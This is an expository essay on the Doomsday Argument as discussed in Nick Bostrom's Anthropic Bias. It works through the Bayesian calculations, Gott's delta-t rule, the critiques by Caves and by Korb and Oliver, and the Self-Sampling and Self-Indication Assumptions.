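# The Doomsday Argument in Nick Bostrom's Anthropic Bias

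## The Carter–Leslie argument and the assumption behind it

The Doomsday Argument is a probabilistic argument about how many humans will ever live. Someone alive around the year 2000 has a birth rank of roughly 60 billion, which is their position in the order of all human births. That rank is somewhere in the middle if humanity dies out within a few centuries, but at the very beginning if humanity lasts for millions of years and settles other planets. According to the argument, we should consider early extinction more probable than we otherwise would, because a rank in the middle is much less surprising than one at the very beginning.

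Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, treats the argument as part of the wider study of observation selection effects. An ordinary selection effect comes from the way people gather data. If a net cannot hold fish shorter than six inches, a catch of a hundred longer fish is no evidence about the smaller fish in the pond. An observation selection effect arises because someone must exist in a suitable place to have any data, so better ways of gathering data cannot remove it. For example, our observation that intelligent life evolved on our planet is poor evidence that it evolves easily, because every observer, however rare observers are, comes from a planet where it did.

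Bostrom's main aim in the book is to develop a method for reasoning with evidence filtered in this way, and his second is to apply it to questions in cosmology, evolutionary biology and philosophy. In the notes to the book's online *Preprint archive*, he describes the Doomsday Argument as a test case for any such method. He thinks the argument fails to establish its conclusion, but that most of its critics have rejected it for bad reasons.

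### Who found the argument

The cosmologist Brandon Carter, who coined the term "anthropic principle" in 1974, was the first to think of the Doomsday argument, but he did not publish it. Bostrom gives the rest of the history in chapter 6, *The Doomsday Argument*. The philosopher John Leslie heard rumours of Carter's idea from the physicist Frank Tipler and in 1989 was the first to set it out clearly in print. The physicist Holger Bech Nielsen seems to have had the idea by 1981, perhaps also under Tipler's influence. In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a version he had arrived at independently, which uses only humanity's past to predict its future and leaves out ordinary estimates of risk.

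Carter (1983), *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, does not contain the Doomsday Argument, although other accounts cite it when dating the argument to that year. The paper is about our past. Life on Earth took about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilisation, and the Sun will burn steadily for a total of about 10 billion. Carter saw no reason why two unrelated periods should be similar in length, unless the evolution of observers normally takes far longer than a star allows and we are one of the rare cases that finished in time. He concluded that our evolution included at least one highly improbable step and probably no more than two. His reasoning does not involve birth ranks or future populations. He comes closest to the Doomsday Argument in the printed discussion after the paper, where he says that one might well discuss a man-made ecological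 disaster in anthropic terms, but adds that this has nothing directly to do with the paper.

In *Doomsday Revisited*, Carter (2022) recalls presenting the argument at a meeting in Cambridge some forty years earlier and leaving it unpublished, which agrees with Bostrom's account. Carter had at first mistakenly assumed that the human population always doubled at a constant rate. In that case, the people now alive would be about as numerous as everyone who lived before them, and our place in history could be typical only if a drastic cut-off came within a few generations. Carter then learned from United Nations estimates that each doubling had taken about half as long as the one before, with roughly 10 billion lives in each of some ten doublings. On those figures, about 100 billion people have already lived, and the likely number of future lives is of the same order.

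The argument philosophers debate is therefore largely Leslie's. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?*, which later tried to reconstruct Carter's reasoning from the 1983 paper, quotes Leslie as "working only from rumours" about it.

### Bayes' theorem and the two urns

Leslie gave the argument the form of a calculation with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. One starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis, which is the probability it had before the evidence came in. One multiplies it by the probability that the evidence would have if the hypothesis were true, and divides by the sum of these products over all the hypotheses. The result is the posterior probability. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

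P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not-H) × P(not-H)]

Bostrom illustrates the rule with two urns that look alike. One holds ten balls and the other a million, and the balls in each carry the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. A coin toss selects the left-hand urn, and a random draw from it produces ball number 7. Before the draw it was an even bet that this was the ten-ball urn. The chance of drawing number 7 is one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one, so the posterior probability of the small urn is

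(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.99999,

or 99.999%. Ball number 7 exists in both urns and is strictly compatible with either. It is simply a far commoner result with ten balls than with a million.

In the analogy, the balls are people, their numbers are birth ranks, and the urns are two possible histories of humanity, one short and one long. A low birth rank favours the short history. But the analogy has an obvious gap, because no one picked you at random the way the ball was picked from the urn.

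### The Self-Sampling Assumption

Bostrom fills the gap with a rule of reasoning called the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA). Under this rule, you should reason as if you were a random draw from all the observers in your reference class, which is whatever set of observers it is right to count for this purpose. The choice of that set becomes the central dispute later on. Gott had earlier written that one's location among observers is "picked at random". Bostrom avoids that wording and says "as if" because there is no evidence that anything did the picking.

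The case for the rule rests partly on its uses in science and partly on thought experiments, which Bostrom presents in the chapter *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*. In the simplest, Dungeon, a hundred prisoners sit in a hundred cells, of which ninety are blue on the outside and ten are red. You are one of the prisoners and know nothing else about your cell. Most people agree that you should be 90% confident that your cell is blue.

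Betting supports this answer. If all the prisoners bet on blue, ninety of them win; if they toss coins, about fifty do. Counting winners is not quite enough, though, since a list that matched each prisoner's name to the right colour would produce a hundred winners, and nobody in the dungeon could know which list to follow. Certainty of blue would also produce ninety winners, but prisoners who were certain would accept a bet on blue at any odds. The better argument is that 90% is the only shared degree of confidence that a bookmaker cannot exploit. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar to any holder in a blue cell. Prisoners who are 95% confident will pay 95 cents each, so the group spends $95 and collects $90. Prisoners who are 80% confident will sell such tickets for 80 cents each, so the group takes in $80 and pays out $90. The group breaks even only at 90%.

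How the prisoners got into their cells makes no difference. They may have drawn lots, or have been there since the beginning of the universe. The reasoning requires only that they don't know the colour of their cells, so the urn analogy need not fail just because no hand draws us from an urn.

The prisoners all live at the same time, whereas the Doomsday Argument concerns people throughout history. Leslie gives an example involving people who live at different times. Three people in one century each receive an emerald, and five thousand people in a much later century each receive one too. You have an emerald but do not know which century you are in. If every recipient bets on the later century, five thousand win and three lose, so it seems sensible to reason as if you were a random member of the group, even though its members live centuries apart.

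Both examples still differ from the Doomsday Argument in that they fix the number of observers in advance, while the argument compares hypotheses on which different numbers of people exist. Bostrom's Incubator (version I) is about the smallest case in which the number varies. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin. If the coin falls tails, the machine makes one room containing a man with a black beard. If it falls heads, the machine makes two rooms, one containing a man with a black beard and the other a man with a white beard. The rooms are dark, everyone knows the set-up, and you are one of the men. Bostrom asks how confident you should be that the coin fell tails, first in the dark and then after the lights come on and you see that your beard is black. He considers three answers.

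| | Probability of tails in the dark | Probability of tails after seeing a black beard |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (the coin alone) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Model 2 (SSA) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Model 3 (SSA and the Self-Indication Assumption) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

On Model 1 only the fairness of the coin matters, while on Model 2 the beard is also evidence. Given tails, the only man has a black beard, so the probability of finding a black beard is 1. Given heads, one of the two men has a black beard, so by SSA the probability is 1/2. Bayes' theorem then gives tails a probability of (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3. (The book's sentence explaining these figures swaps heads and tails, both in print and online, but the formulas next to it are correct.) Model 3 adds the Self-Indication Assumption, the rule that one's own existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. This lowers the probability of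 tails to 1/3 in the dark, and seeing the black beard raises it back to 1/2.

Bostrom's chapter contains a short proof that Model 1 is incoherent. While you are in the dark, you know that a white beard would prove heads. Your confidence in heads at that point must be the average of your confidence after seeing white and your confidence after seeing black, each weighted by how likely you are to see that color. Since seeing white would raise your confidence to certainty, seeing black must lower it, but on Model 1 seeing black leaves it unchanged.

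The proof rules out neither Model 2 nor Model 3. The choice between them matters because Model 3 relies on the Self-Indication Assumption, which cancels the Doomsday Argument. Bostrom treats that assumption separately and adopts Model 2 as a working hypothesis, which he revises near the end of the book. Under Model 2, Incubator is a small-scale version of the Doomsday Argument. A black beard, like an early birth rank, occurs whether the world is small or large, but a larger share of the people in the small world have one.

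### From 5% to 98%

The full calculation compares two hypotheses, which for simplicity are the only ones:

- H1: there will have been 200 billion humans in total.
- H2: there will have been 200 trillion humans in total.

Suppose that the ordinary evidence about germ warfare, asteroids and other dangers leads you to give H1 a prior probability of 5% and H2 a prior of 95%. This step leaves your birth rank out of account. By SSA, with all humans as the reference class, the probability of having any particular rank, such as 60 billion, is one in 200 billion on H1 and one in 200 trillion on H2. Hence

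P(H1 | rank) = (0.05 / 200 billion) / (0.05 / 200 billion + 0.95 / 200 trillion) = 50 / 50.95 ≈ 0.98.

The probability of the short history has risen from 5% to about 98%. Any rank below 200 billion would give the same answer as 60 billion, because the update depends on the ratio between the two totals. H2 has a thousand times as many people as H1, so such a rank multiplies the odds in favour of H1 by a thousand.

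Leslie stressed that the argument shifts probabilities and that the result depends on the prior, so the argument does not by itself show that extinction is 98% likely. Someone who starts by giving H1 a probability of 0.001% ends at about 1% and can still reasonably expect a long future. We also have some control over the risk. Leslie hoped that people who accepted the argument would work harder on nuclear disarmament or early warning of meteors, which would lower the prior probability of extinction.

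The size of the shift also depends on what kind of uncertainty the prior expresses. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* starts from even odds between the same two totals, for which the standard calculation gives the short history a probability of 1000/1001, or 99.9%. But if early extinction happens by chance to some fraction x of all species like ours, someone who knows that x is one half should not shift at all on learning of an early birth rank, since half of all early-ranked people belong to short-lived species. If every value of x is initially equally likely, the probability of early extinction rises from 50% to about 86%. The full thousandfold boost applies only in the extreme case where someone is sure that species like ours either all die early or all survive. This is a serious qualification to the book's arithmetic, but anyone who is unsure of x should still shift toward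 early extinction.

### The missing state of ignorance

Everything in the calculation follows from the priors by arithmetic, except for the claim that one's rank has a probability of one in 200 billion on H1 and one in 200 trillion on H2. Bostrom finds a gap in the support for that claim. In Incubator, you spend some time in the dark without knowing which beard you have. None of us has ever been similarly ignorant of living at this point in human history, so it is unclear why we should treat our rank as something we might have found to be different.

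Such a question sometimes has a good answer, and *The Doomsday Argument* returns to the urns to show this. Mr. Simpson draws ball number 7 and insists that the odds are still fifty-fifty, because he thinks number 7 was equally likely to come from either urn. We can correct him by asking how likely he would have thought number 7 was for each urn, with the ball in his hand but before looking at it. He would have said one in ten for the small urn and one in a million for the large one. If he stands by that, he must accept the 99.999% probability that the urn is the small one, whether or not he actually paused before looking. The method works as long as the imagined pause removes only his knowledge of the number. It would fail if, say, he knew that any pause before looking meant the draw was rigged to yield ball 6 or 7, because the pause would then give him information he does not actually have.

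To convert a sceptic in the same way, the doomsayer has to describe a situation that meets three conditions:

1. In it, the sceptic does not know his birth rank.
2. The sceptic now thinks that the probabilities used in the Doomsday Argument, both the ordinary estimates of risk and those given by SSA, would be the rational ones to have there.
3. If he added his birth rank to what he would know there, he would have exactly the information he has at present, leaving aside what is irrelevant.

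This is an odd state to imagine, because the sceptic must know everything we know about weapons, asteroids and technology but have no idea how many humans came before him.

Bostrom tries to construct such a case using alien species, then argues that it fails. Suppose scientists announce that either we are the only intelligent species or we are one of a million, all similar to ours in nature and population. At first, further evidence favours the million. The sceptic now has no idea of his rank among all observers, so he applies SSA to all of them. Later evidence shows that we are alone. His information is then the same as it is today, his rank among all observers is 60 billion, and Bayes' theorem seems to produce the shift towards doom.

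The flaw is that the sceptic knew all along that he was about the 60 billionth human. He didn't know where our species came among the others. Suppose the species come one after another and have 200 billion members each. He can then put nearly all his probability on overall ranks of about 60 billion, 260 billion, 460 billion, and so on. When he learns that we are alone, a rank of 60 billion is as probable given a long human history as given a short one, so the probabilities of the two histories don't shift.

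Bostrom presents this as an unresolved problem, not a refutation of the argument. Someone might still describe a situation that meets all three conditions, though a stubborn sceptic could then change his mind about what would be rational there instead of accepting the conclusion. Many people find the comparison with the urns persuasive without such a situation, but those who don't need not accept the probabilities the calculation requires.

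### What follows if the argument works

Even a person who accepts all of this need not expect extinction soon. One reason is that their prior for it may be low, as in the 0.001% example. Another is that the argument is about the number of births, and only indirectly about years. If there will be 200 billion humans in all, 140 billion are still to come. That would take 1,400 years at 100 million births a year, and 140,000 years at a million a year. Carter now concludes that either a large population will end in catastrophe within a few generations or a shrinking one will last much longer. He even finds this somewhat reassuring for people who fear a world war in their lifetime. If about 100 billion lives are still to come, the roughly 10 billion people who might be caught up in such a war are a minority of them, and we should not expect to be in that minority.

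Our descendants might also change so much, through evolution or technology, that they no longer belong in the reference class. The argument would then show only that this change will probably happen before the total number of humans who have ever lived becomes vastly larger than it is now. Finally, Bostrom mentions the possibility that there will be infinitely many humans. Everyone would then be, in a sense, infinitely early, and it is unclear what the argument would imply.

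## Prior probabilities: Gott's rule and the objections of Korb and Oliver

The Carter–Leslie calculation needs a prior probability, such as the 5% that rose to 98% in Bostrom's example. Gott's version seems to do without one. It predicts how long humanity will last from how long it has lasted so far, using a rule that Gott also applies to monuments, governments and Broadway musicals. Bostrom thinks its main flaw is that it leaves out the prior. Much of Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver's 1998 criticism of the Carter–Leslie version also concerns priors.

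### Gott's delta t argument

Gott had the idea in the summer of 1969, when he visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He recounts in *A grim reckoning* (Gott 1997) that he saw nothing special about the timing of his visit, so he reasoned that there was a 50% chance he was seeing the Wall during the middle half of its life. At the start of that middle half, a quarter of the Wall's life would be over and its future would be three times as long as its past, while at the end its future would be a third as long as its past. He told a friend that, with 50% probability, the Wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later, within that range.

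To put this generally, let r be the fraction of a thing's lifetime that has already passed. Gott assumes that r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The future is (1 − r)/r times as long as the past, so:

- with 50% probability, r lies between 1/4 and 3/4, and the future is between 1/3 and 3 times the past;
- with 95% probability, r lies between 1/40 and 39/40, and the future is between 1/39 and 39 times the past.

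Equivalently, the probability that a thing will last at least another Y times its present age is 1/(1 + Y), so anything has an even chance of doubling its age. Stonehenge, which Gott took to be 3,868 years old when he saw it that same year, had a 95% chance of standing for between 99 and about 151,000 more years.

Gott allows some exceptions. You can't use the rule at a friend's wedding to forecast how long the marriage will last, because you are there to see it begin. You can't use it on the universe either, because intelligent observers appeared only long after the Big Bang and see only part of its history. He says the rule is most useful where there are no statistics on how long similar things last, and he thinks humanity is such a case.

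Gott's *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (*Nature*, 1993) puts the total lifetime of our species at 0.2 to 8 million years, with 95% confidence. The calculation assumes that 200,000 years have already passed, which leaves between 5,100 and 7.8 million years to come. Bostrom prefers to count births. Because the population has grown, a random human is more likely to live late in our history so far than early in it, so births rather than years should get equal probabilities. With 60 billion births behind us, the 95% interval runs from 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion births still to come. If the population levelled out at 12 billion people who each lived for 80 years, there would be 150 million births a year, and humanity would have a 75% chance of ending within 1,200 years.

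These forecasts can be more optimistic than the ones people start with. Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (2006), point out that someone who thought intelligent life had almost no chance of lasting a million years would become more optimistic on adopting Gott's rule, which puts the chance at about one in five. The Carter–Leslie version, by contrast, can only shift probability towards a shorter future.

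### Two objections and an eight-year-old wall

Bostrom's main objection in *The Doomsday Argument* is that the rule ignores everything we know about a thing except its age. If you belong to a terrorist group that is going to blow up Stonehenge tonight, you know Stonehenge is much less likely to last another year than the rule implies. Gott could restrict the rule to things we have no other relevant information about, but then he could not apply it to humanity, since we know a good deal about the dangers we face.

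Bostrom also argues that the rule can fail even when we have no such information, because we are more likely to observe things that last longer. If you could have visited Berlin before the Wall went up or after it came down, finding it standing is some evidence that it lasts a long time. Gott's rule leaves this evidence out. To use the rule properly, you would have to be convinced that your visit was bound to fall within the Wall's lifetime, however long that was.

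An example invented for this report shows how much the two objections matter. Suppose a wall is 8 years old and we want to know whether it will last more than 32 years in total. Gott's rule gives this a probability of 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. Now suppose that, before learning the wall's age, we think it is equally likely to last any length of time up to 200 years, based on the history of similar walls. The answer then depends on how we came to visit the wall.

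| Assumptions | Weight of each total lifetime T above 8 years | Probability of lasting beyond 32 years |
|---|---|---|
| Gott's rule | 1/T², with no upper limit | 25% |
| Uniform prior up to 200 years; the visit must fall within the wall's lifetime | 1/T, up to 200 years | about 57% |
| Uniform prior up to 200 years; the visit falls at random in a fixed, longer period | equal, up to 200 years | 87.5% |

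If the visit must fall within the wall's lifetime, the longer the wall lasts, the less likely we are to arrive when it is 8 years old, so each lifetime T gets a weight of 1/T. The probability that the wall lasts more than 32 years is then ln(200/32) / ln(200/8), or about 57%. If the visit could instead have fallen at any time in, say, a thousand years, a wall that stands for 160 years is four times as likely to be there when we arrive as one that stands for 40, but only a quarter as likely to be exactly 8 years old if it is there. These effects cancel, so all lifetimes between 8 and 200 years remain equally likely, and the probability of more than 32 years is 168/192, or 87.5%.

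### When is the rule sound?

The physicist Carlton Caves arrived at both objections independently, three years after Bostrom first published them. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, proves that the cancellation in the last row of the table occurs with any prior, if the thing was equally likely to have begun at any time. Learning that it is in progress multiplies the probability of each lifetime T by T, and learning its age then divides it by T. This leaves the original prior, minus the lifetimes shorter than its present age.

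Caves argues that Gott's rule fails because it ignores what the visitor learns from the thing's age. A random visitor has an even chance of arriving in the first half of a thing's life, and Gott's percentages are right for a visitor who knows that the thing is in progress but doesn't know how old it is. Once the visitor learns its age, the probabilities depend on the prior for its total duration. Suppose you wake up in a locked room with a timer that will release poison gas after it has run for 30 minutes. If you can't read the timer, you may treat every moment of the 30 minutes as equally likely to be the present one. If you can see that it has run for 20, you know that you have 10 minutes to live, but Gott's rule gives you a two-thirds chance of at least 10 more.

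Caves also proposed a bet. In 1999 he collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. By Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of living to twice its age. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live that long. By his own rule, Gott could expect to gain $3,000. (The 2000 paper says $6,000, but an even chance of winning $2,000 or losing $1,000 is worth $500 per dog.) Gott replied, "I don't do bets." Caves's 2008 sequel, *Predicting future duration from present age*, reports that all six dogs had died before reaching twice their 1999 ages.

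Gott thinks the bet was unfair, because the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) argues that the rule should be tested on whole samples and does well on them. On the day his *Nature* paper appeared, 44 plays and musicals were running in New York. Forty had since closed, all within his 95% limits. Of the 313 heads of state and government then in power, the outcome was settled for 312, and the rule was right about 295 of those, or 94.55%. But these samples mix things of all ages, and Caves agrees that the rule works for such samples. The results therefore don't support using it on one thing whose age we know, which is what a forecast for humanity requires.

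The 95% limits are also so wide that outcomes will very rarely fall outside them. The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument* (2003), compares Gott's tests to testing whether a coin is fair by checking that a hundred tosses produce between 1% and 99% heads. The rule also makes much more specific predictions, which look wrong. In 1969, when the Soviet Union was about 50 years old, the rule gave it a one-in-forty chance of lasting more than another 1,950 years. In 1993 Gott, aged 46, predicted with 95% confidence that he would live for between 1.2 and 1,806 more years. That prediction will almost certainly prove correct, but the same rule gave him a one-in-three chance of living to 139.

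Gott defends his rule on theoretical grounds by arguing that it does have a prior, and that this prior is the right one for someone who knows nothing. He borrows it from the statistician Harold Jeffreys. In Jeffreys's example, a traveller arrives in a town of unknown size, where the trams are numbered from 1 upwards, and the first tram he sees is number 100. He wants to estimate how many trams there are. Jeffreys gave each possible total n a prior weight of 1/n, which favours no particular scale. The chance of seeing number 100 is also 1/n for any total of at least 100, so the posterior weight is 1/n², and there is a 50% chance of 200 trams or more. Gott's rule gives the same answer. Gott accepts that someone with actual statistics on lifetimes should also multiply by the lifetime, as Caves does. But he argues that if even the typical lifetime is unknown, and the Jeffreys prior is applied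 to that, the weight for a lifetime T is 1/T with or without the correction.

Monton and Kierland defend Gott in a similar way. They say the prior can describe our ignorance about things now in progress, instead of about all such things past, present and future. The prior then already includes the correction for catching a thing in progress, and Caves would be making it twice. They don't think rationality requires either choice of prior. Caves shows that a prior of 1/T² over all such things leads to Gott's predictions, and that it becomes Jeffreys's 1/T once we know the thing is in progress. So there is little disagreement about the mathematics. Gott's rule is right for someone who has no idea, even roughly, of the timescale involved, and the main dispute is over how often anyone is that ignorant. Caves thinks such ignorance is rare, because human lifespans, changes of management and erosion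 all set timescales for the things on Gott's list.

Monton and Kierland defend a weaker claim than the rule. They think that greater age is often a sign that something will last longer into the future, though how strong a sign depends on the prior, and for adult humans greater age is a sign of less time left. Suppose you visit a park of geysers on another planet, knowing nothing about geysers, and learn that one has been erupting for 10 minutes and another for 10 years. It seems reasonable to expect the second to go on longer. Sober would not accept even this without evidence. He cites the biologist Leigh Van Valen's finding that, within various groups, the risk that a genus or family dies out does not depend on how long it has existed. In the absence of data, he writes, "you should go out and get some." That seems good advice about species, where data exist, but it doesn't help the visitor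 to the park decide what to expect in the meantime.

Bostrom's objection about other evidence therefore seems decisive against Gott's forecast for humanity. Gott himself cites the average duration of mammal species, about 2 million years, so he is not in the position of Jeffreys's traveller. The objection about catching things in progress is harder to apply, because no human could have observed the world before there were humans, whereas a tourist could visit Berlin before there was a wall. In the *Preprint archive*, Bostrom complains that Caves seems unaware of the Carter–Leslie version, and says that the interesting problems begin when the competing hypotheses imply different numbers of observers.

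### Korb and Oliver's track record

Korb and Oliver published their objections in the journal *Mind*, in *A refutation of the Doomsday Argument* (1998). Bostrom replied there with *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking* (1999), and they responded the same year. Bostrom's chapter *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* reviews the exchange and answers four objections.

Korb and Oliver's first objection is that a good method of inference should do better than a coin toss in the actual world. They imagine a population that dies out after 1,000 people, each of whom uses the Doomsday Argument to infer that the total will be no more than twice their own birth rank. The first 499 are wrong and the other 501 are right, which Korb and Oliver call "a lousy track record."

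Bostrom replies that 501 is still more than half, and that the score is so close to half only because Korb and Oliver chose the boldest prediction a doomsayer would accept at even odds. More cautious predictions are right much more often. If everyone infers that the total is at most three times their rank, 667 are right and 333 are wrong. If they infer that it is at most thirty times their rank, 967 are right and 33 are wrong. The imaginary doomsayers also follow Gott in knowing nothing except their rank, whereas Leslie's doomsayers would use any other evidence they had.

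Korb and Oliver responded that the advantage over a coin toss becomes as small as one likes as the population grows. This is true at twice the rank, but a bet one regards as even should win about half the time. At three times the rank, the success rate stays at about two thirds however large the population. They also argued that doomsayers cannot defend themselves by taking only the favourable bets, since the principles that recommend the other bets would still be wrong. They compared the case to a Dutch book, a set of bets that someone with inconsistent beliefs regards as fair but is certain to lose money on. Bostrom points out that the people in their example can expect to make money.

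He is right that the example does not show the method to be worse than tossing a coin, but it also does not show that a particular person should trust the method. The people who come first make all the mistakes, and the score would be much the same in any population. As with Gott's predictions about plays and world leaders, a good average over everyone does not settle what someone with a known rank and other evidence should believe.

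### The baby paradox

Korb and Oliver's second objection applies the argument to a single life. They number the minutes of your life from the first in which you knew the argument could be applied to your lifespan. If you are now in minute one, they say, you should expect to die before you finish reading their article. The mathematician Jean-Paul Delahaye had earlier noticed that the argument seems to apply to individual lifespans.

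Bostrom's simplest reply is that this leaves out the prior. A healthy reader's chance of dying in the next half hour is tiny to begin with. If it were one in ten million, a thousandfold increase would raise it only to about one in ten thousand.

Bostrom doesn't think the reader should make even that shift. Korb and Oliver assume, without giving a reason, that the reference class contains only moments at which someone is aware of the Doomsday Argument. They also leave out the moments of other people's lives, although we know roughly how long those lives last. Bostrom holds that leaving out such outsiders makes the calculation invalid, and that including them cancels the shift. Leslie rejects the requirement to include outsiders, so he would have to rely on the other replies.

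### A sample of one

Korb and Oliver also argue that one observation is far too small a sample to change anyone's mind. They say the prior will dominate the result unless we artificially limit the hypotheses, for instance by considering only two urns. They accept that a single ball can make a large difference in that case.

Bostrom answers with a proof that the number of hypotheses does not matter. If every hypothesis has a prior probability above zero, even the least likely one can rise to probability 1 after a single observation, provided that the observation is possible on that hypothesis and impossible on all the others. This refutes the general claim, but it does not help the doomsayer much, because a birth rank of 60 billion rules out only totals below 60 billion and so can never prove that the total is small.

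A better reply is that our birth rank favours a total of 200 billion humans over 200 trillion by the same factor of a thousand, however many other hypotheses we consider. Korb and Oliver are right that the final probabilities also depend on how the prior is spread over the other totals, but that is no reason to think the shift must be small.

### A larger hypothesis space

Their last objection is that we can make the predicted date of doom as late as we like by considering more hypotheses. Suppose we give equal prior probability to every total number of humans up to some maximum. The higher we set the maximum, the larger the total we should expect, even after applying the Doomsday Argument.

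Bostrom observes that this reasoning isn't specific to the Doomsday Argument. If it worked, anyone frightened by the Cuban missile crisis could have reassured themselves by considering larger possible populations. The prior has to come from an assessment of the actual threats to humanity, and it should be the same whether or not someone accepts the Doomsday Argument. He also finds a uniform prior implausible, because a total between 100 and 500 billion is surely much more probable than one within a similarly narrow range starting at 10²⁰.

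He then argues that the shift is large even with Korb and Oliver's prior. They consider totals of 1 billion, 2 billion and so on up to 2,048 billion, and assume that you are the 60 billionth human. According to Bostrom, the expected population is 994 billion before the Doomsday Argument and 562 billion after it, a cut of over 43%. This understates the cut, because the 994 billion counts only people still to come (half the difference between 2,048 and 60 billion), while the 562 billion includes the 60 billion already born. The expected total beforehand is halfway between 60 and 2,048 billion, or 1,054 billion, so the cut is about 47%. Counting only future people, the expected number falls from 994 to 502 billion, or by just over 49%.

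If the maximum is raised so that all totals up to 1,000 trillion are equally likely, the expected total is about 500 trillion before the Doomsday Argument and 103 trillion after it. Korb and Oliver are right that the expected population rises with the maximum, but the proportion that the argument removes also rises, from 47% to 79%.

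## The sampling step: may you treat yourself as a random human?

Bostrom's calculation raises the probability of a short human history from 5% to 98% only if you may reason as if you were a random draw from all humans. Several popular objections are that you may not. A more serious objection is that you may, but that you were also more likely to exist at all if there are many people. This second assumption exactly cancels the shift towards doom.

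### Objections to the random draw

One objection to the Doomsday Argument is that a Cro-Magnon man who used it would have expected far fewer humans than there have already been. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom replies that any probabilistic method misleads some people in unusual positions. If all humans guess that they are not among the first tenth of humans, 90% of them will be right. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, add that ordinary statistics carries the same risk, because unlucky measurements can lead a correct calculation far from the truth. They also note that in ordinary statistics the unlucky measurements are usually hypothetical, while here the misled people really exist. Bostrom's reply shows that one failure does not refute the method but, like his reply to Korb and Oliver, it is only about averages.

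The philosopher Mark Greenberg raised two further objections in a 1999 review of Leslie's book. One is that we must be alive when we consider our place in history, so the argument should leave out everyone who is not alive now. Bostrom answers that you must be alive whenever you are thinking, but you can be wrong about when that is. In *A Critical Look at Mark Greenberg's attempted refutation of the Doomsday argument*, Bostrom (2001) imagines that amnesia has made you forget your birth rank. Someone reliable tells you that there will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans in total. You have no reason to think you are any particular one of them, so you should give each possible rank the same probability. When you relearn your rank, you have the same information you have today, so you should draw the same conclusion today.

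This reply is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the amnesiac gives the two totals their ordinary probabilities. Anyone who thinks that being alive is evidence for the larger total will reject that assumption and say that learning the rank only returns the probabilities to their ordinary values.

Greenberg also objects that "soon" means soon after whoever is speaking, so people stand in the same relation to "doom soon" whenever they live. Bostrom resolves this by replacing "soon" with a definite number, such as 200 billion humans in total.

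Other critics say that they could not have been a 16th-century human. Bostrom replies that SSA is only a rule for assigning probabilities given what you know, and implies nothing about who you could have been. Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, supports this reply with a poker example. If someone is dealt ten royal flushes in a row, you should suspect cheating even if you believe that everything happens by necessity, because it was very unlikely that ten royal flushes would turn out to be the necessary outcome.

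Another objection is that we know more about ourselves than our birth ranks, so we can't count as random samples. Bostrom points out that a ball drawn from an urn is still a random sample after you have read its number, or even examined it under a microscope. Someone reading a Swedish newspaper on the Stockholm subway should not conclude that they are probably American because there are more Americans. But if they didn't know which country was larger, being Swedish would be some evidence that Sweden was, and knowing their own genome would not weaken that evidence.

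This shows that extra knowledge does not rule out treating yourself as random, but it does not show that you should. As Brewer and colleagues explain, Radford Neal proposed in 2006 that we use all our knowledge by asking how probable it is that someone with exactly our memories exists. Your memories include your approximate birth rank, and the probability that a person with that rank and those memories exists is the same for every total number of humans large enough to include the rank. Neal's approach therefore produces no shift towards doom. The shift appears only if you also assume that you were equally likely to be any of the people who exist.

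### Counting the outsiders

Bostrom limits the random draw with what he calls the no-outsider requirement, under which a calculation that uses SSA must not leave out anyone who belongs in the reference class. He also uses this requirement against the baby paradox.

Suppose you know that the universe contains a million small civilisations, each with 200 billion people over its whole history, and a million large ones with 200 trillion each. Humanity is one of them, and the ordinary evidence about its dangers gives a 5% probability that it is small. You then take account of two facts about yourself:

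1. You are human. A large civilisation has a thousand times as many members as a small one, so a random person is a thousand times as likely to be human if humanity is large. The probability that humanity is small falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 1,000), or about 0.005%.
2. You are among the first 200 billion humans. This is certain if humanity is small and has a probability of one in a thousand if it is large. The odds that humanity is small rise by a factor of a thousand, which brings the probability back to 5%.

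If you ignored the aliens, you would take only the second step and end up at 98%.

The result depends on knowing what proportion of civilisations are small. If you have no information about this, your early rank is evidence that small civilisations are more common than you thought, which makes ours more likely to be small. The Doomsday Argument can therefore hold even if you suspect that aliens exist.

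In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000), the physicist Ken Olum says that our prospects should not depend on aliens in regions that can never affect us. Bostrom replies that distant observers don't change the physical chances of anything on Earth, only what it is reasonable to believe, and that beliefs about distant places are often connected with beliefs about nearby ones. This answers the objection that the aliens would have a mysterious physical influence on us. But Olum also objects to changing our *estimates* because of them, and Bostrom mostly restates that we should.

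### The Self-Indication Assumption

In the alien example, all the civilisations actually exist. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) applies the same reasoning to populations that are merely possible. If one hypothesis implies a thousand times as many observers as another, your existence multiplies its odds against the other by a thousand.

Let P(n) be the ordinary probability that there will be n observers in total. SIA multiplies this by n. By SSA, the probability of having your particular birth rank is 1/n, provided that n is large enough to include it. The two factors cancel:

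n × P(n) × 1/n = P(n)

In Bostrom's example, SIA lowers the probability of 200 billion humans from 5% to about 0.005%, and learning your rank raises it back to 5%. The two shifts cancel for any number of hypotheses and any reference class, as long as you use the same class in both steps.

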